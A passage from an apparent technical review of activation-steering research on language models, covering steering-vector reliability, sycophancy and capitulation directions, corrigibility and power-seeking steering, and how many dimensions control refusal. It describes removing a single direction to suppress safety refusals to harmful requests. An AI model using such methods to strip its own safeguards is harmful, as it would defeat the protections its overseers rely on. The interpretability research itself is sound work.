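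Liu and Chen then penalised DAS in GPT-2 for producing unusual activations in later layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty reduced the share from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry most of the natural variation. The remaining successes still came almost entirely from the planted pathways.

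These experiments show what DAS does when a shortcut exists, but they don't measure how often real models contain one. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of ordinary patches, additions and DAS directions depended strongly on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was when DAS was barred from using the strongest direction of natural variation and the direction it had found before. In that case, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task failed the range test in Qwen, and none did in Pythia-6.9B.

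The low rates are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to the planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes in the three easier versions but at most 2.6% in the in-range version. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final position, so it would miss pathways through attention like those Tanyel and Ayvaz found.

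## Behavioural traits: effects that vary from prompt to prompt

Most of the cases so far concern a narrow decision, such as which name, verb or tool comes next. Researchers also steer broader traits, such as corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These traits appear differently from prompt to prompt, and a vector that strengthens one on average often weakens it on many individual prompts.

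### One vector for every prompt

The usual method is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is a difference of means computed from paired prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied it to 36 traits in Llama 2 7B Chat, using questions with two possible answers. For the trait of preferring immediate rewards, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The procedure has four steps:

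1. Write the question twice, adding the answer that matches the trait to one copy and the opposite answer to the other.
2. Record the state at the answer token after layer 13 in both copies, and subtract the second state from the first.
3. Average these differences over 250 questions to get the steering vector *s*.
4. Add *s* at layer 13 on 500 new questions, and measure how much the logit difference between the matching and the opposite answer changes.

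Steering raised the logit difference on average across all traits, but lowered it on about a third of the questions, making the matching answer less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% for individual traits. For the six traits that responded least, steering lowered the logit difference on about half the questions, as we would expect if the vector were unrelated to the trait.

### How an average hides opposite effects

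Suppose a vector raises the logit of the matching answer by 1 relative to the opposite answer, and raises the logit of the letter A by 2 relative to B. The table compares this vector with two simpler ones on a test where the matching answer is A in half the questions and B in the other half.

| What the vector changes | Effect if A matches | Effect if B matches | Average effect | Questions that move the wrong way |
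|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait only | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0% |
| Trait and letter | +3 | −1 | +1 | 50% |
| Letter only | +2 | −2 | 0 | 50% |

The first two vectors have the same average effect, but one of them fails on half the questions. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues had earlier traced part of the unreliability to such preferences for particular answer tokens.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports a case like the last row. In SmolLM3-3B, a sycophancy vector shifted the balance between A and B by several logits in the same direction on every question, whichever answer was sycophantic. Adding the vector and subtracting it both lowered the average probability of a sycophantic answer, because the unsteered model already gave such answers nearly always. For example, a logit difference of 3 in favour of the sycophantic answer gives it a probability of 95%. If that answer is A on half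 the questions, a shift of 3 logits towards A raises the probability to 99.8% on those questions and lowers it to 50% on the rest, for an average of 75%. A shift of the same size towards B gives the same average. Someone who tested only one sign could wrongly conclude that the vector controls sycophancy.

### Do the training differences agree?

Braun explains the varying results mainly by directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual training differences and *s*. Traits with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Steering also worked better for traits whose matching and opposite states were further apart along *s*, relative to their spread.

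When the training differences point in different directions, they partly cancel in their average, *s*, which makes *s* shorter. For the traits that responded best to steering, a typical training difference was about twice as long as *s*. For those that responded worst, it was more than four times as long. If all differences had the same length, their average cosine similarity with *s* would be about 0.5 for the best traits and less than 0.25 for the worst. So even for the best traits, *s* only roughly approximates what changes in an individual pair.

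Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the length of *s*, because Braun adds *s* at its original length and a shorter vector usually has a smaller effect. Length does not explain why agreement is also linked to the share of questions that move the wrong way, because rescaling a small vector changes the size of its effect but not the sign.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found a similar pattern in six newer models and 38 datasets. The correlation between agreement and the average steering effect, measured within each model, ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across the models. Both studies show only a correlation, and another of Braun's experiments suggests that raising agreement does not by itself make steering more reliable.

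In that experiment, Braun compared seven types of training prompt. Some added an instruction to show or avoid the trait, or five worked examples. These additions made the training differences agree more closely, but no type of prompt clearly produced better vectors, and steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43% of the test questions. An instruction probably changes the activations in a similar way in every pair, which raises agreement whether or not the model represents the trait along one direction.

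The formula for small changes points to the same limitation. The same vector *s* is added to every prompt, so its effect, *w·s*, can vary between prompts only if *w*, the output's sensitivity to the state, does. Directional agreement instead measures how much the differences between training states vary. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes the unpredictable effects of some directions to erratic changes in this sensitivity from one input to the next.

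Which questions move the wrong way also depends on the vector. For a given trait, vectors from different types of prompt had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. They mostly succeeded on the same traits, but their effects on individual questions were much less correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated. One vector may therefore fail on a question where another vector for the same trait works well.

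### Clustered directions and curved steering

If no single vector suits every prompt, the best one may depend on the state being steered. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in Llama 3.2 1B, using prompts about corrigibility. They clustered the states for one of the two answers and computed a steering vector for each cluster from the paired states. These vectors differed substantially from the overall vector and formed groups of their own.

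This describes the geometry of the states but does not show that each cluster's vector steers its own prompts better. Clustering can also create some of the differences. If a cluster's states happen to be high along some unrelated direction, and their partners are less extreme, the cluster's vector will include a component pointing back along that direction.

Raval and colleagues' steering method adapts the displacement without using the clusters:

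1. Map the states to a small set of new coordinates with kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation after a polynomial transformation.
2. Compute the difference between the two groups' means in the new coordinates, and move the current state a chosen distance along it.
3. Convert the result back to an ordinary state with an approximate inverse, and restore the part of the original state that the mapping lost.

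A straight step in the new coordinates can be a curved path in the original space. For example, suppose the states lie on a circle and the trait corresponds to the angle. Increasing the angle by 90 degrees moves (1, 0) to (0, 1), a displacement of (−1, 1). The same increase moves (0, 1) to (−1, 0), a displacement of (−1, −1). The two displacements are perpendicular, so no fixed vector can produce both.

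The table compares this method with adding a difference of means in Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows give the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. The last four give the increase in a language model's rating of written answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Trait | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
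| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, but in only three of the eight comparisons of written answers. The multiple-choice exception was corrigibility in Llama, where Raval and colleagues found the clusters. Clustered directions alone therefore poorly predict whether curved steering will help.

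The length of the displacement may explain why corrigibility is the exception. For the other three multiple-choice traits, curved steering tended to move a state further when its paired state was further away, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. For corrigibility the correlation was −0.42, so states further from their pairs tended to move less.

The largest gain, for corrigibility in Phi, is hard to interpret because the straight direction barely affected any of the four multiple-choice traits in that model, although it raised the ratings of written answers by 61 to 90 points. The two methods also move a state by different distances at the same strength setting. A comparison at equal distances would show how much of the gain comes from the curved path and how much from a longer step. We would also need the effect of a whole-state patch to find out how much of the gap at this site the curve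 closes.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A vector that steers every prompt successfully may still differ from the direction the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument with a matrix *J* that contains the sensitivity of every next-token logit to every entry of the state. A small addition α*v* changes the logits by α*Jv*. If there is a vector *v*<sub>0</sub> with *Jv*<sub>0</sub> = 0, then

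α*J*(*v* + *v*<sub>0</sub>) = α*Jv* + α*Jv*<sub>0</sub> = α*Jv*.

Adding *v* + *v*<sub>0</sub> thus has the same effect on the output as adding *v*. The same holds for any multiple of *v*<sub>0</sub>, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent and the steering vector is not identifiable from its effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath state three assumptions:

- The network is differentiable almost everywhere, so that *J* exists.
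- The prompts are varied enough for different levels of the trait to produce distinguishable states.
- *J* is not zero, so steering can affect the output at all.

The proof also relies on the linear approximation and on there being a suitable *v*<sub>0</sub>, which the three assumptions do not guarantee. A model has many more logits than entries in its state, so every direction could affect some logit. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are equivalent on all prompts only if the same *v*<sub>0</sub> has no effect on any of them.

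To support the existence of such directions, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how the states varied over 200 prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found substantial variation in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 states can vary in at most 199 dimensions in any model. The measurement also doesn't show which directions affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the connection between the variation and its effect on the output.

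#### The test with perpendicular vectors

Their main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts and added a random vector perpendicular to it. They then used classifiers to score the trait in answers to 100 new prompts, with and without the random vector. They compared the scores using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean *d* was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

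The trait scores were therefore similar, but the outputs differed. In a separate test, a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector changed the logits 54 to 84% as much as the steering vector did in Llama, and 85 to 105% as much in Qwen. The random vectors clearly affected the output, but mostly in ways the classifiers did not measure. The trait scores sometimes differed too. In a test on different kinds of prompt, Cohen's *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

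They also point out that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 27 to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. Geometry explains much of this difference. Adding a perpendicular vector of equal length shifts the state by one vector length, while replacing the steering vector with a perpendicular one shifts it by √2 lengths. If the logits responded equally to all directions, the first change would be 29% smaller. For Qwen, it was 27 to 33% smaller.

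A further test compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the same states. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 but produced similar trait scores. Two vectors with little effect would also produce similar scores, so this comparison is informative only if each vector changes the trait substantially compared with no steering.

Braun's results are better evidence that different vectors can steer the same trait. Vectors from different types of prompt raised the average logit difference by similar amounts, even though their cosine similarities were low. The refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared are another example.

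A successful addition shows that a vector is sufficient to change the output, but it does not identify the direction the model itself uses. Patching can distinguish some vectors that addition cannot. Suppose the output equals the first entry of the state, and the states for two inputs differ by (1, 0). Adding either (1, 0) or (1, 1) raises the output by 1. Patching along (1, 0) also raises it by 1, but patching along (1, 1), scaled to length 1, raises it by only ½. Removal can also distinguish such vectors, because its effect, like that of patching, depends on the state's coordinate along the direction.

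### Adding and removing a tendency to ask questions

*From Behavior to Mechanism* tests both adding and removing a direction in Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts contain a mild conflict of values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise, and the model sometimes asks for clarification instead of answering. The direction is the difference between the average activations before these two kinds of response, taken at layer 40 on the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often the model asked for clarification on 50 held-out prompts when the direction was added at layer 40 at every token position.

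| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses asking for clarification | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

A strong enough addition thus produces the behaviour on most prompts. But the strongest addition is about as long as a typical state at this layer (median length 12.1), so the result does not show how much of the behaviour the model normally produces through the direction. The study used a random direction as a control for removal but not for addition. Even so, the additions probably did not merely disrupt the model, because positive and negative strengths had opposite effects.

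Removing the direction at all 80 layers tests whether it is necessary. This eliminated more than half of the requests for clarification. In one half of the prompts, 7 of the original 21 requests remained and 2 new ones appeared. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses, but it lowered the number of requests only from 21 to 19 in that half and left it unchanged in the other. The direction is therefore necessary for most of the requests but not all.

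Self-repair along the same direction cannot explain the cases where the behaviour survived, because the intervention removed that direction at every layer. The model may have used other directions in those cases. Alternatively, on some prompts, a coordinate of zero may still lead the model to ask a question instead of answering.

The direction may also represent something that comes before the decision to ask. A linear classifier using the larger model's own states predicted that model's behaviour with an accuracy of up to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier using the states of a separate model with 1 billion parameters, which had not written any of the responses, still reached 0.72. Part of the difference between the two groups is therefore a property of the prompts, probably how ambiguous they are.

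### Removing the tendency to give in

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studies capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each answered up to 568 trivia questions. When a model answered correctly, the user expressed doubt, cited an expert, sounded upset or appealed to other people's opinions. A flip is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one.

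To find a direction, they compared the states before flips with those before answers that the model kept, using only questions that produced both outcomes. They decided in advance that a direction had to pass a validation gate with two conditions:

- On questions left out of its computation, its coordinate had to separate flips from kept answers with an AUROC of at least 0.70.
- The AUROC had to exceed the average for shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations.

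As a positive control, the same procedure found a direction that separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models. The procedure can therefore find a direction when the difference is clear. The capitulation direction passed the gate in the three largest models and failed in the five smaller ones.

Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction at every layer in two of the models that passed and, as a negative control, in one that had failed.

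| Model | AUROC | Passed the gate? | Flips before removal | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | no | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | yes | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | yes | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |

In Qwen2.5 7B, the flip rate fell from 17.8% to 13.0%, so about a quarter of the flips depended on the direction. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the better a direction passes the gate, the larger the effect of removing it. Three models are weak evidence for this, particularly because the interval for the negative control includes a fall of 4.8 points, the same as in Qwen2.5 7B, so the control does not show that the rejected direction has a smaller effect. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is clearer, because its interval excludes a 4.8-point fall.

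It is also uncertain what the direction represents. Each question appeared only once with each type of objection, so every comparison between a flipped and a kept answer to the same question also compared two types of objection. When Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each type in Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.50. The original direction is therefore unlikely to reflect only the type of objection, but it could partly reflect it.

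#### Five measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil also describe five technical choices that can change the results:

- **Numerical precision.** Running a model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed about 10% of the labels.
- **Withdrawn answers.** In Qwen2.5 1.5B, simple doubt caused more flips than emotional objections did. Counting withdrawn answers as flips reversed the order, although the reversed difference was not statistically significant.
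- **Wording of the objection.** Some models replied to the claim that their friends disagreed by saying that they had no friends. Such replies accounted for 50 to 99% of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.
- **Software.** The program used for removal made Llama 3.1 8B repeat itself in 13% of its responses, with or without the removal. The standard program did so in under 1%.
- **Statistical thresholds.** The two-standard-deviation rule worked poorly for individual attention heads, whose scores with shuffled labels varied widely. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rejected a head with an AUROC of 0.840 that passed a stricter test correcting for the number of heads.

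The removal results are evidence that, in one model, the behaviour partly depends on the direction. They don't show whether the direction is sufficient, because Aamir and Bin Adil did not add it to see whether it makes a model give in.

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that adding a single direction strongly steers the broader trait of sycophancy. However, that direction captures only part of the change in the model's state when a prompt brings out sycophancy. For refusal, restoring a single coordinate recovered almost all of the refusal signal lost in an earlier removal. As with Foo and Lee's rescue, this result measures only how much of the lost signal returns.

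## Instructed refusal, category decisions and in-context tasks: how many dimensions are enough

When one direction produces only part of a behaviour, researchers can use several directions at the same site. They have tried this for refusals, for decisions about categories of request and for tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. They settle on anywhere from one to 92 dimensions, and much of this variation comes from how they build and test the subspaces.

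### What additional dimensions can add

An intervention of rank *k* sets, shifts or removes *k* coordinates of a state instead of one. If *d*<sub>1</sub>, …, *d*<sub>k</sub> are perpendicular unit vectors, a patch changes the base state to

*h*<sub>b</sub> + (*d*<sub>1</sub>·Δ)*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + (*d*<sub>k</sub>·Δ)*d*<sub>k</sub>.

Patching as many directions as the state has entries is the same as patching the whole state. Adding dimensions can therefore close only the part of a gap that arises at the patched site, not the part that passes through other sites. Subspaces trained on the output are an exception, because patching them can have a larger effect than patching the whole state.

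Adding fixed amounts α<sub>1</sub>, …, α<sub>k</sub> along *k* directions shifts every state by the same vector, α<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + … + α<sub>k</sub>*d*<sub>k</sub>. Adding a single direction, scaled to match this sum, has exactly the same effect. Extra dimensions therefore give the experimenter more vectors to choose from, but they allow a new kind of effect only if the amounts depend on the input.

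Suppose a model stores a category as (1, 0) or (0, 1). Turning the first state into the second takes a shift of (−1, 1), and the reverse takes a shift of (1, −1), so adding one fixed vector can't do both. One direction is still enough if how far and which way we shift along it depend on the state. With *d* = (0.71, −0.71), subtracting 2(*d·h*)*d* from the state *h* turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 0).

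An early method of this kind is Low-rank Representation Steering, from 2024, which adds a vector that depends linearly on the current activations. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* compares it with fixed vectors in a small artificial classifier. The low-rank method did better when the activation space was constrained and when steering required a more complex transformation, but it needed more data on easy tasks. Krasheninnikov and Krueger (2024), in *Steering Clear*, found a similar trade-off, also without using a language model. Fixed vectors became less effective when features were more densely packed, when more attributes were steered at once and when attributes had more possible values. More flexible methods became less effective only when data were scarce.

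In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to reproduce, in the original language models, the gains from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. One fixed vector at each chosen layer recovered over 85% of the gain on most tasks. When they intervened at only one layer, a fixed vector worked well in the early and middle layers but poorly near the output.

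Cai and colleagues then kept a single shared direction but let the strength vary with each token's state. This improved the results at all four late layers they tested, whereas a constant-strength version with the same number of parameters did not. Both versions use one dimension, so rank alone does not determine what an intervention can do. They suggest that a late intervention leaves few layers to turn a constant shift into different effects for different inputs.

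### One dimension for safety refusals, more than five for instructed ones?

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest rank *t* at which a subspace reliably controls it, both by addition and by removal. The researchers look for two signs:

- Up to *t* dimensions, each additional dimension strengthens both interventions, or at least does not weaken them.
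- Beyond *t* dimensions, further ones make little difference.

An intervention's score is the share of answers that show the intended change and are also coherent, so nonsense in place of a refusal does not count as a success.

One study compared two kinds of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Safety refusals are responses to harmful requests. Instructed refusals occur when the prompt tells the model to decline everything, even a harmless question about nuclear fission and fusion. For safety refusals, the researchers computed differences between states at the last token of harmful and harmless prompts. For instructed refusals, they had the model write a refusing and a helpful answer to the same harmless question, then compared the states at the last token of each answer.

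From 200 such differences of each kind, they extracted 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions. They did this with k-means, with principal component analysis and with singular value decomposition (SVD), which resembles principal component analysis but does not first subtract the average. They tested addition on 50 harmless requests, and removal on 50 prompts in each of four settings:

1. Harmful requests alone.
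2. Harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests.
3. Harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything.
4. Harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

One dimension was enough for safety refusals in both models. Adding a single direction induced refusal almost as well as adding larger combinations, and removing it suppressed refusal in the first two settings. The safety subspaces had little effect on refusals caused by the instruction to refuse everything, which is good evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ.

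The subspaces from the written answers did not reliably control instructed refusal, even with five dimensions. In Llama, removing them was ineffective in all four settings. In Qwen, removing them changed the refusals but also made the answers much less coherent.

#### Did the method miss a better subspace?

The Llama result suggests that the way the researchers built the five-dimensional subspace explains at least part of its failure. In one of the four settings, plain harmful requests, removing a single safety direction works. One dimension is therefore enough there, and the subspace fails because it misses a direction that works. It could also be missing a suitable direction for instructed refusals, so its failure does not show that every five-dimensional subspace would fail.

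The choice of token may be the reason. By the end of an answer, the model has already refused or helped, so the state may mainly reflect the wording of that answer. The decision to refuse comes before the first word. A closer match to the safety contrast would compare the states at the end of the prompt, using the same harmless questions with and without the instruction to refuse.

The extraction method also matters. For safety refusals in Llama, k-means and SVD gave effective directions, but principal component analysis did not, possibly because it first subtracts the average, which can remove the useful direction. Suppose two pairs of prompts have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). SVD finds (1, 0), the direction that the pairs share. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so principal component analysis finds (0, 1), the direction in which the pairs differ. *A Unified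 Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also lists the method of learning a steering vector among the factors that affect its performance.

Another possibility is that the researchers removed the subspace in too few layers. They removed it only in the middle third, so later layers could have used the instruction to write the removed coordinates again. The same range was enough for safety refusals, but an explicit instruction in the prompt may be easier to recover.

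Even a clean pattern of improvement and saturation would not establish the smallest rank. Suppose the inputs differ by Δ = (1, 1, 0) and the output is the sum of the first two entries. A researcher whose method returns the three axes in order would get these results from a patch:

| Subspace | Share of the whole-state effect |
|---|---|
| First axis | 50% |
| First two axes | 100% |
| All three axes | 100% |
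| The single direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 100% |

The first three rows meet both criteria for a steering dimensionality of two, but the last row shows that one dimension is enough. The sweep measures how many of the method's own directions are needed to reach the full effect.

In the addition tests, the smallest sufficient rank can't exceed one, because the researchers chose the amount of each direction on validation prompts and kept it fixed for all test prompts. Adding five directions in fixed amounts is the same as adding a single vector, their weighted sum. Only the removal tests can show that a behaviour requires several dimensions.

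### Two dimensions for categories of request

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, varied the rank for a narrower decision. They told models to begin their answer with the word REFUSE or COMPLY, and used 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful content, copyrighted material, sexual content, deception and violations of platform policy. They ran each request twice, once with an instruction to be as helpful as possible and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. They derived the main directions for each category from the differences between the final states of the two prompts.

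They then removed one category's subspace and measured the margin, log P(REFUSE) − log P(COMPLY), on held-out requests from all five categories. The table shows the average absolute change in the margin at one late layer of Gemma 2 9B.

| Rank | Change in the same category | Change in other categories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 0.82 |

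The second dimension doubles the effect on the category itself and triples the effect on the others. The third adds nothing to the effect on the category itself but further increases the effect on the others. Sharma and colleagues choose rank two as a compromise and describe rank one as too weak. However, the rank-one change of 2.1 alters the odds of the two words by a factor of about 8, and rank one is the most selective of the three. The best rank depends on whether the aim is a strong effect or a targeted one.

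The rank-one intervention may also look weak because of how Sharma and colleagues chose the direction. They subtracted the average difference before extracting the components, so their first direction may not resemble the difference of means that controls refusal in other studies. A second component could be making up for this. Testing the difference of means at the same layer would show whether the category decision needs two dimensions.

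Some spread to other categories is expected, because all five end in the same choice between two words. In Llama 3 8B, the subspaces of different categories had an average overlap of 0.83, where 1 means identical. After the researchers removed the two components that correlated most with the decision, the overlap was still 0.67. They suggest that the third dimension captures variation common to several categories. This does not explain why removing it does not also increase the change in the category itself.

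The later directions may be less certain because the researchers estimated each subspace from about 60 training requests. When they removed the decision components and repeated the estimate on resampled requests, the new rank-two subspaces overlapped with the originals by an average of 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral. These overlaps are hundreds of times those of random subspaces, but a different sample of requests would still have given a noticeably different subspace.

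Averaged over the last 12 layers of three models, removing a category's own plane changed the margin by 3.1 to 5.0, while removing random planes changed it by 0.013 to 0.025. But removing a random plane, like removing a single random direction, barely changes a state, so Jiang's variance-matched random directions would be a harder test.

### Several dozen dimensions for tasks learned from examples

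During in-context learning, a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, up → down, big →", it should write "small". Earlier researchers found that a single internal state can partly replace the examples. They took the state at the last arrow, which they call a task vector, and inserted it at the arrow of a new prompt with no examples. The model then often performed the task on the word in the new prompt.

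Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector works like a single example. In a simplified linear model, this restricts the task to a rank-one matrix *W*, which maps every input to a multiple of the same vector. Such a matrix can't swap two vectors *x* and *y* unless *y* is *x* or −*x*. If *Wx* = *y* and *Wy* = *x*, both are multiples of one vector, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Then *Wy* = *c*(*Wx*) = *cy* = *c*²*x*, which equals *x* only if *c* is 1 or −1.

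They tested the prediction in Llama 7B with tasks that run in both directions. Task vectors turned lower-case letters into capitals with 91% accuracy and capitals into lower case with 99%. When a task mixed the two, accuracy was 55%, although the model scored 100% with ordinary examples. The model still produced the right letter, but often in the wrong case. Consistent with the algebra, accuracy was higher for copying (98%), where *y* = *x*, and for antonyms (73%), which roughly resemble *y* = −*x*.

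The number of coordinates can't explain this failure, because a task vector replaces the entire state. The same vector has to work for every letter, as in the swap of two categories above. Using more vectors helped only slightly. In prompts with four examples, Llama 13B's accuracy on two-way tasks was 70.4% with one task vector inserted at the last arrow and 72.5% with a different one inserted at every arrow.

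#### Patching a task subspace

In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used patches, so the size of the change along each direction varied with the query. Their main tasks were 34 factual relations, such as naming a country's capital. For each query, they ran a prompt containing 12 correct examples and a corrupted prompt, for instance one with shuffled answers, then patched the last token's state from the first run into the second. Another task was to infer from examples whether to translate English words into French or Spanish.

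The table gives accuracy in percent. The baseline is the run without the patch, and the last column shows the effect of patching everything outside the subspace.

| Model and task | Rank | Baseline | Correct examples | Whole state | Subspace | Rest of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, facts | 73 | 40.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, facts | 45 | 32.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.0 | 21.0 |
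| Llama 3 8B, translation | 92 | about 0 | 73.0 | 52.6 | 29.6 | 0.7 |

On factual relations, the subspace recovers 79% of the gain from correct examples in Llama and 84% in Qwen, with less than 2% of the dimensions. On translation it recovers only 41%. Judging by the whole-state patch, about 20 points of the 43-point shortfall do not pass through this state. The other 23 pass through it but lie outside the subspace, so a larger subspace could recover only those.

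The rest of the state also matters. In Llama, patching it alone adds nothing on factual relations, but patching it together with the subspace adds 5 points. In another test, Tang and colleagues measured how 12 examples changed the state and added parts of this change to a run without examples. Adding the part inside the subspace gave about 66% accuracy and adding the part outside it gave 58%, while the model reached 75% with the examples in its prompt.

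#### Where the number 73 comes from

To build the subspace, Tang and colleagues paired each state with the output weights for the first token of the correct answer. They found the directions in the states that covary most with these weights and kept enough of them to account for 98% of the total squared covariance. They did not choose the number of dimensions by measuring recovery, so 73 is not the smallest number that recovers 79% of the gain.

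The count depends heavily on the threshold. If five directions account for 90, 5, 3, 1 and 1% of the total, a threshold of 90% keeps one direction, 98% keeps three and 99% keeps four. The estimated rank also fell from 69 to 61 or 62 with more data, and varied between 68 and 74 with the number of examples in the prompt. Tang and colleagues accept that there is no single true rank, and argue only that the number stays small compared with the 4,096 dimensions of the state.

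It is also unclear whether these dimensions represent the task or the answer. The researchers intervened at layer 30 of 32, where the model may already have computed much of the answer, and they chose directions that vary with the answer words. A patch could therefore carry over "Paris" instead of the instruction to name a capital. In that case, the number of dimensions would partly reflect how varied the answers are.

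Their controls do not separate the two explanations. The learned subspace switched the model to another relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same rank and 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task. But an unrelated task also has different answer words, so its subspace should fail under either explanation. The states of prompts in three different formats were more alike inside the subspace than outside it, but those prompts had the same answers. Removing the answers' output directions from the subspace, as Wu and colleagues did with tool names, would be more informative.

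### The smallest working rank and the dimension of a concept

Even a careful measurement of the smallest sufficient rank would not show how many dimensions a model uses for a concept. Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of steering vectors one after another, each constrained to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every layer. A small model scored 67.5% on a science test with the first set alone and 62.0% with the eighth alone. One dimension per layer is enough here, but any of at least eight perpendicular directions at each layer can be used. The cones for refusal showed the same thing at a single site.

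The smallest rank can also be larger than the number of quantities in the concept. An angle is a single number, but if a model stores it as a position on a circle, a patch needs two coordinates to move a state from any point on the circle to any other. A rank of two would then reflect the shape of the representation rather than two separate concepts.

A rank sweep is still useful for comparing subspaces, provided that higher ranks do not score better only because they change the state more or offer more settings to try. Adding the same amount along each of five perpendicular directions shifts a state √5 (about 2.2) times as far as adding it along one. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) avoids this difference in shift size by combining several main directions into one vector and rescaling it to the length of the average difference.

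Equal rank alone does not make a comparison between a random subspace and a learned one fair. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random subspace of rank 73 typically contains only about 13% of the length of a given change, usually less than a learned subspace does. Random subspaces therefore need the same matching as single random directions.

Held-out prompts become more important as an intervention uses more directions. If an experimenter tries five strengths for each direction, there are 5 possible settings for one direction and 3,125 for five directions. The best of 3,125 settings will do well partly by chance on the prompts used to choose it, so a fair comparison has to use other prompts.

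Side effects need to be measured separately at every rank, since removing more dimensions also removes more of what the model uses for other purposes. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends testing steered models on small versions of standard benchmarks and on how well they predict high-quality text. In the refusal study, removing three or five safety dimensions made Qwen's answers less coherent and lowered its score, although one dimension had already controlled the behaviour. The study did not include random subspaces, so its results don't show whether those particular dimensions were needed for coherent text or whether Qwen would tolerate losing any others with as much variance.

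## Tutoring moves and writing style: one layer against several

Adding dimensions to an intervention at one site cannot recover the part of an effect that passes through other positions or layers. Several 2026 studies compare steering at one layer with steering at many, mostly for features of a whole answer, such as a tutor's way of responding or the writing style.

### Why an edit at one layer can fade

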